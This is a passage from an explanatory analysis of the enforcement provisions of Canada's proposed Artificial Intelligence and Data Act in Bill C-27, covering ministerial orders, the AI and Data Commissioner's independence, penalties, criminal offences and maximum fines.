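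The companion document's answer was that companies would have to look for bias before anyone complained, which would protect historically marginalized communities from discrimination on a large scale. This is a good answer for the résumé tool. Although the Act defines biased output in relation to an individual, a company can hardly test for it one applicant at a time and has to compare groups. If the tool recommends 40 of every 100 men for an interview and 25 of every 100 equally qualified women, the totals show the pattern even though no single woman could prove that it kept her from getting an interview. Correcting the bias would help all the women who apply.

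The answer works only where the harm is discrimination on a prohibited ground. *Beyond the individual*, a paper on AI and the law, distinguishes harm to particular groups from harm to society at large, such as damage to elections or the rule of law. Someone could use a chatbot to flood an election campaign with false stories that mislead the electorate without treating any protected group worse than another or injuring any identifiable person. Testing for bias would not detect this, and Sookman also thought that disinformation might fall outside the Act.

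The November 2023 amendments only partly addressed harm to society. ISED made content ranking on social media a high-impact use because of its "broad and cumulative" role in society, and the new section 10 would have required an assessment of "adverse impacts", a term that could include effects on society. But the duty to mitigate still covered only risks of harm and biased output, and the definition of harm was still limited to individuals. Unless regulations required more, a platform might have had to assess how its ranking system affected public debate without having to mitigate any damage it found.

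## Who would have enforced the Act, and with what penalties?

The Minister of Industry would have enforced the duties in Part 1, with help from an AI and Data Commissioner if the Minister chose to appoint one. Police and federal prosecutors would have dealt with the crimes in Part 2. Fines could have reached 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

### The Minister's orders

Sections 13 to 18 of the Government of Canada's tabled text would have let the Minister make six kinds of order.

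| Section | What the Minister could order a company to do | What the Minister needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hand over its general records on risk measures and classification | Nothing |
| 14 | Hand over any further records that regulations required on a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe that using the system could result in harm or biased output |
| 15 | Conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor, at its own cost | Reasonable grounds to believe that it had breached sections 6 to 12 or an order for records |
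| 16 | Take specified measures to address anything in the audit report | An audit of the company |
| 17 | Stop using a high-impact system or making it available | Reasonable grounds to believe that using the system gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm |
| 18 | Publish information about its duties, an audit or corrective measures | Nothing, but the order could not cover confidential business information |

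The Minister could have obtained records easily. Section 13 required no suspicion, and almost any high-impact system "could" result in harm. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on whether the bill respected the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, defended these powers by arguing that businesses have a weaker claim to privacy when a regulator needs their records to check compliance.

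Checking whether the records were true would have been harder. The 2022 text gave nobody the power to enter a company's premises, search its computers or test its AI system. The company could even have done the audit itself, as long as the person who did it had the qualifications required by regulation.

If the Minister had suspected that a firm's résumé-ranking tool marked down women, the Minister could have demanded the firm's records, ordered an audit and then ordered the firm to correct whatever the audit found. Stopping the tool immediately would have been harder. Section 17 does not mention biased output, so the Minister would have had to argue that rejected applicants faced a serious risk of imminent economic or psychological harm. Section 16 might have allowed a shutdown, since it covers "any measure", but only after the audit.

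Under section 26, the Minister could also have passed Firm A's records to a human rights commission if the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe the firm had broken the law the commission enforces. This could have helped applicants who never learned of the bias, but the Minister would not have been required to do it.

Sections 27 and 28 would have let the Minister publish information, either about a breach of Part 1 or to prevent imminent harm. Neither section would have let the Minister publish confidential business information. The Minister could have warned people that a system was dangerous but might not have been able to explain why if the explanation involved a trade secret.

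If a company ignored an order, the Minister could have filed a certified copy in the Federal Court, which would have given the order the same force as one made by the court. A judge could then have punished further disobedience as contempt of court, with a fine or prison. The Act gave companies no appeal against the Minister's orders, so they would have had to ask for judicial review, in which a judge normally decides whether an order was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best decision. By contrast, companies could have appealed the Privacy Commissioner's orders to the new privacy tribunal.

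### A Commissioner inside the department

Section 33 would have allowed, but not required, the Minister to designate a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner, to help administer and enforce Part 1. The Minister could have delegated any power under Part 1 to the Commissioner except the power to make regulations. Until then, the Commissioner would have had no powers. The text sets no term of office and gives no protection against dismissal. The law firm BLG (2022) noted a possible exception to the need for delegation, since the regulations on administrative penalties could have let the Commissioner impose them without a delegation from the Minister.

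Critics objected that the department responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry would also police it. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, an internet policy campaign group, warned the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that such a ministry would have "a strong temptation to look the other way" (*Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group told the same meeting that a Commissioner who served at the Minister's discretion would have no independence.

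*AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the Commissioner instead be an independent officer of Parliament, modelled on the Privacy Commissioner. Both Houses would approve the appointment to a seven-year term, and the cabinet could dismiss the Commissioner only for cause and at the request of both Houses. The Commissioner would also take complaints from the public.

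The government had already replied in its companion document of March 2023. It argued that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement decisions would affect policy, and the two had to develop together in the early years under the Minister's direction. The Commissioner's work would be separate from ISED's other activities, starting with education and assistance and later including enforcement.

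This argument has some merit, because an inspector who discovers that a rule on bias testing is unworkable for small firms should have a quick way to get it changed. But an independent commissioner can also tell a minister that a rule does not work, and the Privacy Commissioner has recommended changes to federal privacy law for years. The government also defended the arrangement as suitable for the early years, but nothing in the Act would have ended it.

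In November 2023 ISED acknowledged the concern about a conflict of interest. Its amendments would have written several powers for the Commissioner into the Act, including powers to:

- demand a company's "accountability framework", a written account of its staff's responsibilities, its risk and data policies and its training
- demand the company's own assessment of whether a system was high-impact, and tell the company, with reasons, whether the Commissioner agreed
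- audit a company that had probably broken the rules or was likely to, which could include entering its premises, copying its data and testing its systems

The Commissioner would also have had to publish a report on enforcement every year.

Under these amendments, the Minister could have asked the Commissioner to audit a company, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds. This would have protected companies from a hostile minister. The critics worried more that a minister would be too lenient with companies, so the important change for them was that the Commissioner could have started an audit without the Minister's permission.

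Only the Minister would still have been able to order a company to correct a breach or shut a system down, and the amendments would have strengthened these powers. After an audit, the Minister could have stopped any AI system if there was no way to make the company comply, even if the system posed no imminent danger. A Commissioner who caught a leading Canadian AI company breaking the law would therefore have had to persuade the Minister, who was responsible for helping that industry grow, to act.

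The Commissioner would also have remained an ISED official, and if the Minister appointed nobody, the Minister would have exercised the Commissioner's new powers. Balsillie and colleagues argued that the amendments completely failed to address the conflict of interest. That criticism seems too harsh about the changes to investigations, but it is fair about the orders that would have followed an investigation.

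### Administrative penalties and regulatory offences

A company that breached its duties could have faced either an administrative monetary penalty or a prosecution.

An official can impose an administrative monetary penalty without a criminal trial. Under section 29, the purpose of these penalties is to promote compliance "and not to punish". The section sets no amounts or maximum, whereas the privacy statute capped its administrative penalties at the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue. Nobody could have imposed such a penalty under AIDA until the cabinet made regulations, which could also have specified whether each day of a continuing breach counted as a separate breach.

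The Charter would still have put some limit on the penalties the cabinet could set. It gives people charged with an offence rights such as a fair hearing before an independent judge. The Department of Justice Canada explained that these rights can also apply to a penalty that is out of proportion to what the regulator needs to secure compliance, because such a penalty is a punishment. Companies could therefore have challenged ruinous amounts in court.

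According to the companion document, the government planned to introduce these penalties only once the system had "sufficiently matured". Until then, if a company ignored advice and publicity, the Minister could have issued an order or referred the case for prosecution, but could not have imposed a modest fine.

Section 30 makes it an offence to breach any of sections 6 to 12. Anyone carrying out a regulated activity also commits an offence by obstructing or misleading the Minister, someone acting for the Minister or an independent auditor. Prosecutors would have to prove the breach beyond a reasonable doubt, but not that the company intended it. The company could then avoid conviction by showing due diligence, meaning that it took reasonable care to prevent the breach.

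If Firm A never published the description of its tool because an employee forgot, the employee's failure would be enough to prove the offence, unless Firm A showed that it happened without the firm's knowledge or consent. Firm A would probably have a due diligence defence if it had assigned the task, set a deadline and checked on progress, but probably not if it had never given anyone the job.

The Minister could have referred a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada but could not have decided whether to prosecute. This would have stopped a minister from using the courts against a company they disliked. It would have done less to prevent leniency, because prosecutors would have relied largely on evidence from the department's investigations.

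Section 29(3) would have prevented the government from using both penalty proceedings and prosecution for the same act or omission. Once officials had begun penalty proceedings over Firm A's missing description, prosecutors could not have charged the firm for it, even if they later learned the omission was deliberate.

### The general offences

The crimes in sections 38 and 39 would have applied to any AI system, whether or not it was high-impact. The police would have investigated these crimes. According to the companion document, the Minister could not have used regulatory powers, such as demands for records, to investigate them.

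Section 38 makes it a crime to possess or use personal information to design, develop, use or make available an AI system, if the person knows or believes that the information came from an offence. This includes acts committed abroad that would be offences in Canada. The crime does not require harm, so a developer that trained a model on medical records it knew hackers had stolen would be guilty even if it never released the model.

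Section 38 would not have covered all data collected in breach of privacy law, because the bill's privacy statute made only certain breaches offences. According to Charland and colleagues, collecting data without consent was not one of them. Training an AI system on millions of photographs gathered from the internet without consent might therefore not have been a crime, even if gathering them broke privacy law. Defying the Privacy Commissioner's order to stop would have been an offence, and section 38 could then have applied to information collected afterwards.

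Section 39 creates two crimes, and both require actual harm. A person commits the first by making an AI system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing or being reckless as to whether its use is likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to someone or substantial damage to someone's property. In Canadian criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a risk and goes ahead anyway. A person commits the second by making a system available with intent both to defraud the public and to cause an individual substantial economic loss, if its use then causes that loss.

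Suppose a company releases driver-assistance software although its own tests show that the software often fails to detect cyclists at night. If the software then misses a cyclist who is seriously injured, prosecutors could charge the company with the first crime. If no cyclist is hurt, the company has not committed that crime, however reckless the release was. The company also has not committed it if it ran no tests at night and never realised there was a danger, although it might then have breached section 8 if the software was high-impact.

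Section 39 would not have covered several kinds of serious misconduct. A lender that knowingly released a faulty credit tool, costing its customers a great deal of money, would not have committed a crime under the Act unless it intended to defraud or the tool also caused serious harm of another kind. The section would also have applied only to making a system available, not to running one. The companion document suggested that prosecutors could instead use the Criminal Code to charge an operator who showed reckless disregard for people's safety.

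The Conservative member Rick Perkins argued in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023) that the bill could send an academic to prison for up to five years for developing a system that a company commercialised years later. This seems incorrect for an academic who acted in good faith. Developing a system is a crime only under section 38, which requires illegally obtained personal information, and section 39 requires the academic to have made the system available with a guilty state of mind. But the Act has no exception for academics, so one who released a complete system knowing it was likely to injure people could have faced prison if it injured someone.

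### The maximum fines

Prosecutors could have pursued any offence in the Act through either of the two main procedures in Canadian criminal law. Summary conviction is simpler, with a trial before a judge alone and lower maximum sentences. Indictment is more formal and is meant for serious cases.

The table shows the maximum fines in Canadian dollars, including the amounts for a company with $100 million in revenue and one with $2 billion. The percentages apply to gross global revenue in the financial year before sentencing.

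| Offence and procedure | Maximum for an organisation | Revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $2 billion | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory offence, summary conviction | Greater of $5 million and 2% | $5 million | $40 million | Fine of $50,000 |
| Regulatory offence, indictment | Greater of $10 million and 3% | $10 million | $60 million | Fine at the court's discretion |
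| General offence, summary conviction | Greater of $20 million and 4% | $20 million | $80 million | Fine of $100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |
| General offence, indictment | Greater of $25 million and 5% | $25 million | $100 million | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |

Because the maximum sentence was five years less a day, an accused person would have had no Charter right to a jury trial, which applies only when the maximum is five years or more.

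For the smaller company, 3% of revenue is $3 million, so the fixed sum of $10 million sets the maximum. The percentage sets the maximum once revenue exceeds about $333 million for a regulatory offence tried on indictment, or $500 million for the general offences.

The fixed sums would have been hardest on small companies. The smaller company in the table could have been fined up to a tenth of its annual revenue for a regulatory offence, and the larger one at most 3%. A start-up with revenue of $5 million could in theory have been fined $10 million for failing to publish a web page. A judge would be very unlikely to impose that fine, but investors and insurers also consider the maximum. The government promised to take a firm's size into account when it designed administrative penalties, but the bill already set the maximum fines that courts could impose.

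### Disobeying an order

Section 19 requires companies to obey the Minister's orders, but disobeying one would not have been an offence under section 30(1), which covers only breaches of sections 6 to 12.

In many cases, the lack of an offence for disobeying an order would have made little difference. A company that ignored an order to fix its risk measures would probably also have breached section 8, and one that hid records from the Minister could have been guilty of obstruction. The cabinet could also have made disobedience subject to an administrative penalty. The gap would have mattered most for a company that had met all its duties but whose system proved dangerous. If it kept the system running after an order to stop, the Minister would have had to rely on contempt proceedings in the Federal Court. By contrast, under the privacy statute, a company that disobeyed the Privacy Commissioner's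 order could have been fined up to the greater of $25 million and 5% of its global revenue.

The November 2023 amendments did not close this gap. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) combines the amendments with the original text, and sections 29 and 30 keep their 2022 wording. However, because the amendments replaced sections 6 to 12, section 30(1) would have applied to the new duties. The new section 6 required operators to tell people when they might mistake an AI system for a human. An operator that failed to do this for a chatbot could have faced a fine of $10 million or more, even if the chatbot was not high-impact.

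The unchanged wording also caused problems for the obstruction offence in section 30(2). The offence applies to people who carry out a "regulated activity", but the amendments deleted the definition of that term. It protects the Minister, anyone acting on the Minister's behalf and independent auditors, but does not mention the Commissioner, who would now have led investigations. If a company lied to the Commissioner, prosecutors would have had to argue that the Commissioner was acting on the Minister's behalf, although ISED wanted the Commissioner to carry out these functions independently.
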